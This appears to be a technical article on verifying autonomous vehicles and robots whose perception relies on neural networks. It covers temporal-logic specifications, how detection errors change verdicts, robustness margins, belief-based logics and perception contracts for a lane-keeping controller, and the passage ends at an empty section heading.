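# Perception contracts and the verification of autonomous systems that rely on learned perception

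## Autonomous systems whose propositions are computed by a neural network

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft that taxis without a pilot, chooses its own actions from sensor data. In many of these systems, a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules) turns camera images into the few quantities that the rest of the software needs, such as how far the aircraft has drifted from the centre line or whether something is in the road.

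Formal verification tries to prove that a system meets a mathematically stated requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to such a proof: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be proved. For autonomous systems, the property is often a temporal specification, a formula about what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. The formula is built from basic statements like "the obstacle is more than 5 metres away". Each statement is true or false at any given moment, but a machine with a camera cannot check this directly and relies on a neural network's output, which is sometimes wrong.

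### The closed loop, and a car that has to brake

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, divide such a system into four parts: a sensor, a perception component (the network with any code around it), a controller, and the dynamics, meaning the physical behaviour of the machine. Together they form a closed loop, since the controller's action changes the state of the machine and the new state determines the next sensor reading. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write the loop as four equations in discrete time, here with $w$ for the noise:

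$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad y(t) = g(x(t), w(t)),$$
$$z(t) = h(y(t)), \qquad u(t) = c(z(t)).$$

The state $x$ produces a reading $y$, which also depends on disturbances $w$ such as lighting or sensor noise. The perception component $h$ turns the reading into an estimate $z$, and the controller $c$ turns the estimate into an action $u$. The ground truth is the actual value of whatever $z$ estimates. Engineers can usually write down the dynamics $f$ from physics and $c$ from the source code. They also have $h$ in full, though it may contain millions of numbers. The sensor model $g$ is harder to write down because a camera has no closed-form description, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Most earlier proofs about neural controllers avoided this problem by letting the controller read the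 state exactly.

Substituting the equations into each other gives $x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(h(g(x(t), w(t)))))$. A wrong estimate can therefore affect later time steps by moving the machine to a different state, where the camera takes a different picture. The images that the network receives thus depend partly on its own earlier outputs.

The running example comes from Cleaveland and colleagues. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ and speed $v$, and with a time step $\tau$ and braking power $b$ it moves according to

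$$d[t] = d[t-\tau] - \tau\, v[t-\tau], \qquad v[t] = v[t-\tau] - \tau\, b[t-\tau].$$

The controller computes the time to collision, $d/v$, and a warning index that compares the remaining distance with the car's braking distance. In time steps when the detector reports the obstacle, the controller brakes fully if both values have fallen to their thresholds, brakes lightly if only one has, and otherwise lets the car roll. Without a detection, $b$ is zero. Since the controller has no memory, it releases the brakes even if the detection drops out only for a moment. The detector is a version of YOLO11, a widely used image-recognition network, and outputs one bit. Perception errors can enter only through this bit, because the braking formulas use the true distance and speed (strictly, $c$ therefore takes the state as a second argument here).

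The specification requires the car to stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle at all times. In CARLA, a driving simulator, Cleaveland and colleagues started the car 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and ran the scene 500 times; 330 runs ended in a crash. The system is therefore not trivially safe, but the count does not separate crashes caused by missed detections from those caused by the controller braking too late.

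### Propositions, traces and what a finite trace can settle

An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false at each time step and that the logic does not break down further. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines a labelling function $L$ that maps each state to the set of atomic propositions true in it. For the car, we can start with one proposition, *far*, which is true exactly when $d > 5$. The labels at successive time steps form a trace, $L(x(0)), L(x(1)), L(x(2)), \ldots$

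Linear temporal logic, the standard language for such specifications, combines propositions with "not", "and" and a few temporal operators. These connectives and operators have the following exact meanings at position $i$ of a trace.

- "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" holds if there is a position $j \ge i$ at which $\psi$ holds, and $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ up to but not including $j$.
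- "Eventually $\varphi$" means "true until $\varphi$": at some position from $i$ onwards, $\varphi$ holds.
- "Always $\varphi$" means "not eventually not $\varphi$": there is no position from $i$ onwards at which $\varphi$ fails.

"Until" is stricter than in everyday English because $\psi$ must eventually become true. It is also more lenient than "always". A car that stops 8 metres from the obstacle and later rolls into it satisfies "*far* until *stopped*" but violates "always *far*". A related language, signal temporal logic, replaces propositions with thresholds on real-valued quantities and adds time limits. It can also measure by how much a run satisfies a formula. For "always *far*", the measure is the smallest value of $d - 5$ along the run, so a car that comes to rest at 7 metres and stays there passes with a margin of 2.

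The labelling function takes the actual state as its input, but an autonomous system may not fully know that state. Tumova and colleagues give "There is a cup on the table" as a possible proposition for a household robot. Its truth depends on what people do with the cup, so the robot has to look. The true trace, which the labelling function yields from the actual states, can therefore differ from the perceived trace, which the perception component reports.

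Temporal specifications describe infinite runs, but an observer sees only a finite beginning of a run. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, examine what can be determined from that beginning. A finite trace is a good prefix for a formula if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, and a bad prefix if none does. For a safety property, every violating run has a bad prefix, so a finite trace can refute the property. For a co-safe property, which Amjad and colleagues call a "guarantee property", every satisfying run has a good prefix, so a finite trace can establish it. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) includes the theorem that a formula is safe exactly when its negation is co-safe.

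"Always *far*" is a safety property, so one time step at 4.9 metres permanently refutes it. "*Far* until *stopped*" is co-safe. Its verdict is open while the car is still moving and far. If the car then stops, the formula is established, and if the car is neither far nor stopped at some time step, the formula is refuted. Some formulas never get a verdict, such as "Whenever a request comes, an answer eventually follows", because after any finite trace the outstanding answers may or may not arrive.

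Strictly speaking, no finite trace establishes "always *far*" either. Even if the car is standing still at 12 metres, the formula does not rule out that it will roll forward later. The dynamics settle the question in the model of Cleaveland and colleagues, because every run ends in a halt or a collision within a bounded number of steps.

### Acting on an estimate and judging by one

An error in perception can do two quite different things to a temporal specification, depending on who uses the estimate.

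If the controller uses an incorrect estimate, the error can change how the car behaves. Suppose the brakes can reduce the car's speed by 8 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so to keep a 5-metre margin it must begin full braking before the distance to the obstacle falls to 30 metres. Starting at 50 metres, it can go just under one second without a detection. The same gap in detection at 100 metres would have done no harm. The damage depends on where in the state space the error falls, and a perception contract, a relation between ground truth and estimate, specifies which errors the controller can tolerate. The damage also depends on the sequence of errors. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) lists a case in which a perception system ignored a pedestrian after a series of unstable, low-confidence classifications.

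A monitor, a program that follows the run and reports violations, may also use the estimate. Errors in the estimate then affect the monitor's verdict without changing the car's position. For example, if the car has stopped safely at 6 metres but a distance estimator reports 4.8, the perceived trace contains a bad prefix. No continuation can repair a bad prefix, so the monitor records a permanent violation even though the actual run had none.

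Rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, work in a similar way. A reward machine is a small automaton that reads the trace and pays out when the right events have occurred in the right order. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider an agent that must fetch coffee in an office of 108 grid cells, two of which hold a coffee machine. The coffee sensor fires in 99% of the cases where there is coffee and stays quiet in 99% of the cases where there is none. When it fires, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is really at a coffee machine as

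$$\frac{0.99 \cdot \tfrac{2}{108}}{0.99 \cdot \tfrac{2}{108} + 0.01 \cdot \tfrac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

About a third of the positive reports are therefore false, even though most people would call the sensor 99% accurate. This happens because the event is rare and the many cells without coffee produce false alarms. Most earlier methods for learning reward machines from data assumed a perfect labelling function, and Parac and colleagues note that label errors lead those methods to learn the wrong machine. Their method tolerates noisy labels, but it still assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, for instance because a human supervisor decides.

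Acting and judging are clearly separate within a single run, but less so beyond it. During training, a false reward changes the policy and therefore how the system acts. When the controller and monitor share one estimate, their errors coincide. For example, a distance estimator that reads too high delays braking and also causes the monitor to report that the car kept its distance, so the monitor is least useful in the runs where it is needed.

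### What a proof about the network leaves open

One approach is to verify the network by itself. There is a large literature on this and a yearly competition, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem. The size of the networks is one reason. Even if the tools could handle a network of any size, we would still have to decide what they should prove.

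The property usually verified for image networks is local robustness. A network that assigns class $h(y)$ to an image $y$ is robust at $y$, for a small number $\epsilon$, if $h(y+\delta) = h(y)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$. This condition compares the network's outputs with each other and not with the ground truth, so a detector that answers "no obstacle" to every image is robust for every $\epsilon$. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a robustness benchmark with two image classifiers that get only about 60% of unperturbed images right. Robustness is still useful because it rules out one kind of erratic behaviour near the checked images. However, it gives no information about images further away, which make up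 most of what the camera will capture.

Verifying the braking car requires a different statement, namely that the detector reports an obstacle for every image that shows one. A verifier could use this statement if somebody could write down the set of images that show an obstacle, but nobody can. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) noted early on that an image classifier should ideally agree with human labels, which is not a formal specification in the usual sense. Mitra and colleagues make the same observation about lane markings, which nobody can realistically define by the colours of pixels. It is easy, however, to require that the estimated distance to the lane centre be close to the true distance, since this requirement relates the estimate to the state of the world without referring to the image.

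A confusion matrix records, for each true class, how often a classifier reports each possible class, so it takes the ground truth into account. But it averages over a fixed dataset, whereas the images the classifier receives in closed loop depend on the system's own actions.

Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the whole system instead of the object recogniser. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to formalise and does not refer to the network. *VERIFAI* (2019), a software toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, used this approach to test perception components inside the closed loop against a system-level specification. The approach seems right, and the braking example depends on it. But a proof about the whole loop needs a model of $g$, the camera and the scene in front of it, and as Akinwande and colleagues stress, the resulting guarantee holds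 for the real system only to the extent that the sensor model is faithful.

### "Sound" and "with confidence"

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a property that the model violates. Methods commonly achieve this by over-approximation, which means computing a set that contains everything the system can do, and possibly more, and checking that the whole set is safe. A sound method may fail to certify a safe system because some of the extra behaviours in the set are unsafe. Methods that only check samples can instead certify an unsafe system. Among the tools that Kaulen and colleagues list, SobolBox searches for violations at well-spread sample points, and its developer describes its positive answers as high-confidence but unsound.

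Even a sound proof comes with a caveat, because many of these algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance, so, as Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output does so only within $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn a proof.

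The phrase "with confidence" applies to statements drawn from data. Cleaveland and colleagues observed 330 crashes in 500 runs, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the chance of a collision. That chance, about 0.66, is for a single run of the car. The 95% describes the procedure: if the experiment were repeated many times, at least about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true chance. The same interpretation applies to conformal bounds, which derive a limit on perception error from the ranked errors in a calibration dataset. High confidence can accompany a high probability of crashing, as in this experiment, and neither number applies to weather or roads that the simulator never produced. Mitra and colleagues say that the assurances of any perception model fitted to a stored dataset are similarly limited, and are valid only while the deployed system stays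 within a narrow operating domain, the range of conditions that the data represent.

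## How detection errors change the truth of a temporal specification

Suppose the perceived trace of a completed drive satisfies the specification. Whether the true trace also satisfies it depends on the kind of errors the perception component made, and only partly on their number. Some kinds of error can never make a violation appear to satisfy the specification, however often they occur.

### Which errors break the inference

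Take the requirement "always, if a pedestrian is present, the car stops within 5 seconds". Since "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", we can write it as

$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{not } \textit{pedestrian}\ \text{ or }\ \text{eventually}_{\le 5\,\text{s}}\ \textit{stopped}\big).$$

Here "not" appears only directly in front of a proposition, a form logicians call negation normal form. They call a proposition or its negation a literal. Every formula has an equivalent in this form. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, list the rewriting rules. A double negation cancels, "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "not φ, or not ψ", and "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ". Similar rules cover the other temporal operators.

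The one-sided rule applies to a formula φ in this form. Suppose that whenever a literal of φ holds at a position of the perceived trace, it also holds at that position of the true trace. Then if the perceived trace satisfies φ, so does the true trace.

Under the condition of the rule, correcting the perceived trace to match the true one can turn literals of φ from false to true but never from true to false. A true conjunction or disjunction stays true when more of its parts become true. If "φ₁ until φ₂" held because φ₂ was true at position $j$ and φ₁ at every earlier position, it still holds with the same $j$ after the correction. Formulas built with the other temporal operators also stay true, so if φ holds on the perceived trace, it also holds on the true one.

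The pedestrian formula has two literals, "not *pedestrian*" and "*stopped*". The rule therefore requires that the road really is clear whenever the detector reports it clear, and that the car really is standing whenever the speed sensor reports a stop. A missed pedestrian breaks the first requirement. If someone steps onto the road, the detector misses them and the car drives on, then the perceived trace satisfies the formula and the true trace violates it. A false alarm does no such damage, because it only adds an obligation to stop that the true trace does not contain. (It may still cause a rear-end collision, but this formula does not mention the car behind.)

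The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a shorter deadline can compensate for a known detection delay. Suppose the detector reports every pedestrian, but up to 1 second late. It then violates the condition almost every time a pedestrian appears. However, if the perceived trace satisfies a stricter formula, with a deadline of 4 seconds instead of 5, the true trace satisfies the original formula, because 1 second of delay plus 4 seconds of braking is within the limit.

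For verdicts of "violated", false alarms and missed pedestrians swap roles. The negated formula is "eventually (*pedestrian*, and always within 5 seconds not *stopped*)", and its literals are "*pedestrian*" and "not *stopped*". A false alarm can therefore produce a false verdict of "violated", but a missed pedestrian cannot. So a detector can be accurate enough to confirm compliance but not to prove a violation.

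### Propositions that occur with both signs

Suppose the car must also keep traffic flowing: "always, if no pedestrian is present, the car is moving within 5 seconds". The two requirements together contain both "*pedestrian*" and "not *pedestrian*" as literals. If the detector reports a nonexistent pedestrian for a minute, a car that stands still throughout satisfies the perceived formula while blocking an empty road. The one-sided rule now allows neither misses nor false alarms, so the detector must always be right. The same is true for any "exactly when" requirement, such as "the headlights are on exactly when it is dark".

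Adding a third value, "unknown", relaxes this demand. The detector reports "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" only when the evidence for that report is strong, and "unknown" otherwise. In the formula, the literal "*pedestrian*" counts as true only after the report "pedestrian", and "not *pedestrian*" only after "no pedestrian", so an "unknown" makes both literals false. The one-sided rule applies again, and it requires only that the two definite reports be correct. However, fewer runs get a positive verdict. During a long stretch of "unknown", the car would have to stop and move off again every few seconds to satisfy both requirements.

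We can also carry the third value through the whole formula. With the order false < unknown < true, "and" takes the smaller value of its parts, "or" the larger, "always" the smallest over time and "eventually" the largest. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves "unknown" unchanged. If the definite reports are correct, a result of "true" or "false" is correct too. The calculation takes little compute because it loses information. For example, it gives "*pedestrian* or not *pedestrian*" the value "unknown", although the statement is true either way. An exact evaluation would have to try every way of filling in the unknowns, and 20 unknown steps allow more than a million traces.

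### From an error in metres to a safety margin

Many propositions are thresholds on a quantity, so there is a function $h$ of the state and the proposition holds when $h(x) \ge 0$. For these we can calculate how strong the evidence must be. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $h$, meaning that $|h(x) - h(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$ for all states $x$ and $x'$. If the estimate $\hat{x}$ is at most $\varepsilon$ away from the true state, then

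$$h(x) \;\ge\; h(\hat{x}) - L\,\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert \;\ge\; h(\hat{x}) - L\varepsilon.$$

If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the estimate $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true state $x$, then $h(\hat{x}) \ge L\varepsilon$ ensures $h(x) \ge 0$. For example, suppose a car must stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle, so that $h(d) = d - 5$ and $L = 1$. With an error of up to 2 metres, an estimate of more than 7 metres guarantees that the condition holds, and an estimate of 3 metres or less guarantees that it does not. Estimates between 3 and 7 metres leave its truth unknown. This unknown band is 4 metres wide, which is $2L\varepsilon$.

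Only errors in one direction matter for each literal. A distance estimator that can read up to 4 metres too low but at most 2 metres too high needs the same 7-metre threshold for "far".

The constant $L$ depends on how one writes the proposition. For example, one can write "the time to collision is at least 2 seconds" as $d/v \ge 2$, but $d/v$ has no finite Lipschitz constant near $v = 0$, where a tiny error in speed can change it a lot. For a moving car, $d - 2v \ge 0$ expresses the same condition, and errors of up to 2 metres in distance and 0.5 metres per second in speed change $d - 2v$ by at most $2 + 2 \cdot 0.5 = 3$ metres.

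### Margins for whole formulas

The margin for a single threshold extends to a whole formula. Fainekos and Pappas work with metric temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic, and give each formula a number $\rho$ instead of a truth value. For a proposition, this number is the distance from the current state to the boundary of the region where the proposition is true, negative if the state lies outside that region. "And" takes the minimum of its parts and "or" the maximum. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, "eventually" the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. They prove that if $\rho \neq 0$, the formula has the same truth value on every signal that stays less than $|\rho|$ away from the given one at all times.

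For perception, the given signal is the sequence of estimates and the other is the true run. If the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ and the estimates have robustness $\rho > \varepsilon$, the true run satisfies the formula. If $\rho < -\varepsilon$, the true run violates it. Between these values, the estimates don't determine whether the true run satisfies the formula. To show why a numerical measure is needed, Fainekos and Pappas compare two signals that both satisfy "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One barely satisfies it, and a little bounded noise makes that signal violate it.

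The theorem holds whatever causes the deviation. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues plan for a simplified model of a robot and design a controller that keeps the real robot within a bounded distance of it. If the robot also misjudges its position, the two error bounds add up. With up to half a metre of tracking error and up to 2 metres of perception error, the plan needs a margin of more than 2.5 metres.

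$\rho$ can understate how far a signal can move before the formula's truth changes. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and the formula is "always ($p_1$ or $p_2$)", where $p_1$ holds between −1 and 2 and $p_2$ between −2 and 1. The signal would have to move by 2 before both propositions failed, but the calculation gives 1 because it measures the distance to the nearest edge of each region separately and takes the larger. If the two regions only touch at 0 and together cover the whole line, the calculation gives 0 for a formula that no signal can violate. But $\rho$ never overstates the margin, and it is exact for satisfied formulas that use only literals, "and" and "always", such as "always *far*".

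A more serious limit is that the theorem compares the two signals at the same instant. If the perceived position of a pedestrian lags by a second, the error at each instant is the distance walked in that second, which may be tolerable. But if the pedestrian's presence is reported a second late, the error during that second can't be small, because a yes-or-no report is either right or wrong. Tumova and colleagues describe a separate measure, temporal robustness, for how much delay or advance a formula tolerates.

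Interval semantics handles errors whose size varies. Instead of one $\varepsilon$ for the whole run, each threshold gets a lower and an upper value at each time step, and the minimum and maximum operations act on the lower ends and the upper ends separately. Suppose a car estimates its distance to an obstacle at four successive steps:

| Estimated distance (m) | Largest possible error (m) | Lowest possible value of $d - 5$ |
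|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 7.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The lower end for "always *far*" is 1.5, which is positive, so the true trace satisfies the formula over these steps. A single bound for all steps would have to be 3 metres, which is more than the estimates' margin of 2.2, so it would give no verdict.

This calculation is valid because a formula in negation normal form is monotone, meaning that raising the value of a literal never lowers the value of the formula. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to certify many formulas from one set of lower bounds. It also shows that the error in a formula's value is at most the largest error among the quantities that the formula uses. Nesting more operators therefore does not by itself amplify errors,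 although a formula that covers more of the past uses more quantities, any of which could have a large error.

### Errors accumulate over time

The error bounds so far held without exception, but suppose that at each step there is a probability of 0.001 that a literal of the formula is true in the perceived trace but false in reality. By the union bound, the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability of at least one such error over 100 steps is therefore at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, so the one-sided rule applies to the whole run with probability at least 0.9.

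The union bound holds even when errors are correlated, as they are likely to be across consecutive camera frames. If the errors were independent, the exact value would be $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$, which is close to the bound. If they always came in a block that covered the whole run, it would be 0.001, one hundredth of the bound.

The 0.1 limits the probability that a run both looks good and is bad, not the probability that a good-looking run is bad. If only one run in five looks good, up to half of those runs could violate the specification. The bound also weakens quickly as runs get longer. At ten frames per second, 100 steps last only 10 seconds, and after 1,000 steps the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Keeping it at 0.1 for an hour, or 36,000 steps, would require an error rate per step below 3 in a million.

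Hoxha and colleagues measured how conservative the union bound is in a simulation of a robot at a crossing with pedestrians. The formula required enough room in front of the robot at the current step and the 16 before it, and this requirement was met at every step tested. The permitted failure rate was 10%. A baseline that split this 10% over the 17 steps, giving each step a much stricter bound, certified only 36% of the moments as safe. A monitor that bounded the worst error in the whole window certified 60%, and one that directly predicted the formula's value over the window certified 87%. The union bound does not explain the entire gap, because the baseline also guarded against errors in both directions, while the other two guarded only against overestimates. These figures are for one randomly chosen moment per run. When Hoxha and colleagues required the bounds to hold at every moment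 of a run simultaneously, both of their own monitors also fell to about 36%.

Over an infinite horizon, "always *far*" has probability zero if the chance of a violation at every step is at least some fixed $q > 0$, whatever happened before. The probability of getting through $n$ steps without a violation is then at most $(1-q)^n$, which tends to zero however small $q$ is. With $q = 0.001$, at most 37% of runs go 1,000 steps without a violation, and at most 1 in 20,000 goes 10,000.

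The words "whatever came before" are essential. A detector can keep making errors at a fixed rate without causing violations at a fixed rate, for example because the car has parked. And if the probabilities of a violation at each step add up to less than 1 over all steps, "always" still has a positive probability of holding.

Repeated sensing distorts "eventually" in the opposite direction. The coffee sensor of Parac and colleagues falsely reports coffee in 1% of cases where there is none. If its errors are independent, an agent that crosses 100 empty cells gets at least one false report with probability 0.63, and one false report permanently makes "eventually *coffee*" true on the perceived trace.

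A worst-case bound avoids the problem of infinite time. Suppose the perception error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, and from every state in a set $I$, the controller's response to any estimate within $\varepsilon$ keeps the next state in $I$. By induction, a car that starts in $I$ stays there, so $I$ is an invariant. If every state in $I$ is also more than 5 metres from the obstacle, "always *far*" holds for any length of time, and the proof uses no probabilities.

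One way to build such a controller is to use a control barrier function $h$. Tumova and colleagues describe the case where the controller knows the state. The safe set consists of the states with $h(x) \ge 0$, and the controller may choose only actions that keep $h$ from falling faster than a limit, which shrinks to zero as $h$ does. If the state is uncertain, the action must meet this condition for every state compatible with the estimate.

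The induction requires the error to stay below $\varepsilon$ at every step, which is hard to guarantee. If the error stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability 0.999 at each step, the induction is valid only until the first exception, which may occur within a few minutes on average. Gaussian noise, the usual model in robotics, is unbounded, so no finite $\varepsilon$ can meet the requirement with certainty.

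### Specifications about what the robot believes

Another response is to replace the proposition "this is a car" with "the robot is 95% sure that this is a car", meaning that the robot's software computes a probability of at least 0.95. The software can always check this statement because the probability is stored in its own memory. The probability comes from a distribution over possible states of the world, called a belief.

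*Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) introduced a logic whose formulas can refer to beliefs and to the hidden state itself. *Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vasile, Leahy and colleagues, 2016) presents Gaussian distribution temporal logic, which adds requirements on the uncertainty of an estimate. In its example, a robot has to reach a certain region and bring the variance of its position estimate under 0.1 m² (a standard deviation of about 32 centimetres). Such rules are useful in their own right. For example, Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must stay in one area until its position is certain enough, and must drive slowly whenever it is not.

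Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, apply the idea to object detection. Their robots keep a map in which each landmark has a Gaussian distribution over its position and a list of probabilities for its class. The proposition "robot $j$ is near an object of class $c$" holds if

$$\max_i \big[\, P(\lVert p_j - x_i\rVert \le r)\; d_i(c)\,\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \delta,$$

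where $p_j$ is the robot's position, $x_i$ the uncertain position of landmark $i$, and $d_i(c)$ the probability that it belongs to class $c$. The labelling function thus takes the map distribution as an input in place of the true map. Kantaros and colleagues attach the probabilities to the propositions, and not to the formula as a whole, so that a user can demand more certainty about keeping away from a hostile patrol than about reaching the destination.

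For thresholds under Gaussian uncertainty, the belief version again amounts to a margin. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) requires a linear condition on the state to hold with probability at least $1-\tau$. For the obstacle, with mean estimate $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the condition becomes $\mu - 5 - 1.645\,\sigma \ge 0$. The margin is now a multiple of the current uncertainty instead of the fixed error $\varepsilon$, so the robot can satisfy the formula by measuring more accurately as well as by keeping further away. In the paper's simulations, the planner sends the robot on detours to places where its sensors work well, without any explicit instruction to explore. However, Han and colleagues assume during planning that future measurements will equal their predicted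 values, so the beliefs in the plan may differ from those the robot later has.

A satisfied belief formula does not by itself imply anything about the world. A position filter that underestimates its sensor noise can report a variance of 0.01 m² while the robot is 3 metres from the estimated position. Drawing conclusions about the world from the belief requires calibration, meaning that statements to which the software assigns a probability of 95% are true about 95% of the time. Kantaros and colleagues assume that the noise of the position measurements is known, but the calibration of a neural network's class probabilities has to be checked empirically.

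Even perfect calibration applies to one proposition at one time. The requirement "always at least 95% sure that the obstacle is more than 5 metres away" permits an error probability of 0.05 at each of 100 steps. The union bound on the probability of any error during the run is then 5, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The actual probability depends on how the errors are correlated. If they were independent, fewer than 1 run in 100 would be free of them. If they all stem from one misplaced landmark, the chance of a run with any errors may remain near 5%. To guarantee a 90% chance of an error-free run without knowing the correlation, the robot needs to be 99.9% sure at each step, which increases the margin from $1.645\,\sigma$ to about $3.09\,\sigma$.

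Negation also needs care. Kantaros and colleagues give the mission "do not be near a pole until you are near a person". Its negated proposition is true whenever the robot is *not sure enough* that it is near a pole. With $\delta = 0.05$, a robot that computes a 94% probability of being near a pole complies. Since each proposition has its own $\delta$, the user can fix this by setting the one for poles to 0.95, so that a 5% probability already counts as "near". But the formula still takes the maximum over individual landmarks, so ten possible poles at 4% each all pass, although the chance of being near at least one of them is about a third if they are independent.

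Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin (2019), in *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, define negation differently. In their logic, "not $\pi$" holds only if the robot is confident that the opposite of $\pi$ is true. If the robot's belief is split 60% to 40% between $\pi$ and its opposite, neither $\pi$ nor "not $\pi$" holds, so the value is again "unknown". Han and colleagues build their negated conditions the same way. This seems clearly the better choice for safety requirements, because uncertainty then never counts as compliance.

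Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, evaluate the formula on the true state of the world. A drone has to visit region 1 and then region 2 without knowing where they are. Each cell of the map has a true label and a probability for each possible label. The true labels determine whether the drone has completed the task, and the probabilities only guide its search. Taheri and Aksaray object to probability thresholds because they ignore every label below the cut-off and treat all those above it as equal, which leads to inefficient plans. To connect the probabilities to the true labels, their method assumes that the drone reads the labels of its own cell and nearby cells without error. They consider this unrestrictive because modern sensors are accurate. That may be reasonable for a colour-coded region, but it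 excludes the errors that a neural detector makes at close range.

### Propositions without an agreed ground truth

All of these methods assume that the proposition is true or false in the world, whether or not the robot knows which. "The pedestrian intends to cross" would be useful to a planner, but it is a harder case because no instrument measures intentions, observers disagree about them, and the pedestrian may not have decided. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) note in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a proof requires the system and its properties to be well-defined within a formalism. The logic allows *intends* as an atomic proposition, but the one-sided rule then has a condition that nobody can check.

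Engineers can replace the pedestrian's intent to cross with something observable, such as "the pedestrian steps onto the road within the next 3 seconds". A recording shows afterwards whether this happened, so engineers can count a predictor's errors. But someone who wants to cross and waits because the car is not slowing down then counts as a "no". Worse, that person would have crossed if the car had braked, so the answer depends on how the car drives. Error rates measured with one driving policy may therefore not hold for another, even with the same pedestrians.

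Human labels are another option, but a guarantee based on them covers only agreement with the annotators, which is worth having as long as one describes it that way. When the annotators split six to four, recording "unknown" seems more honest than treating the majority label as the truth. Specifying the robot's beliefs instead does not help much. "The robot is 80% sure that the pedestrian intends to cross" has a definite truth value, but checking calibration means comparing the 80% with how often pedestrians in such cases do intend to cross, and here there are no outcomes to count.

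The best solution is often to remove the proposition from the specification. In "always, if a pedestrian intends to cross, the car stops within 5 seconds", the proposition appears as the literal "not *intends*". The same monotonicity as before lets us replace this literal with a stronger one, which is true only when the original is. "Nobody is within 3 metres of the road" works if we accept that a person further away does not yet intend to cross in any sense relevant to how the car should behave. The new requirement then implies the old one under every reasonable reading of "intends", and a detector can be tested on it. The drawback is that the car must also stop for people near the road who don't intend to cross, such as those waiting at a bus stop.

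## Perception contracts and the errors a controller can tolerate

A worst-case bound $\varepsilon$ on the perception error can guarantee that a car stays inside an invariant indefinitely, but the same bound must apply in every state. A perception contract lets the permitted error vary with the car's position and the direction of the error.

### A controller that halves the offset

Suppose a car is $x$ metres to the left of the centre line, with negative values to the right. Perception returns an estimate $z$ of $x$, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half of that estimate:

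$$x' = x - 0.5\,z.$$

With perfect perception, $z = x$ and the offset halves at every step, so the set of states with $|x| \le 1$ is an invariant. With imperfect perception, the next state stays in this set exactly when $-1 \le x - 0.5z \le 1$, which we can rearrange to

$$2(x-1) \;\le\; z \;\le\; 2(x+1).$$

At the centre, the estimate may lie anywhere between −2 and 2, so an error of up to 2 metres in either direction is harmless. At $x = 1$, the estimate may lie between 0 and 4, so the error $z - x$ may range from −1 to +3. An estimate that is too low makes the car steer back too little, and the car has no room to move further out because it is already at the edge of the invariant. An estimate that is too high makes the car swing across the centre line, but it has 2 metres before it reaches the opposite edge.

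A symmetric error bound that applies at every $x$ must be safe in the tightest case, so it can be no larger than 1 metre. It accepts a range of estimates 2 metres wide at each $x$, although a range 4 metres wide is safe. A rule that allows errors from −1 to +2 metres if $x \ge 0$, and from −2 to +1 metres if $x < 0$, widens the accepted range to 3 metres. The exact range, the symmetric bound and the two-case rule are all perception contracts for this controller and this invariant.

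### The definition and the theorem

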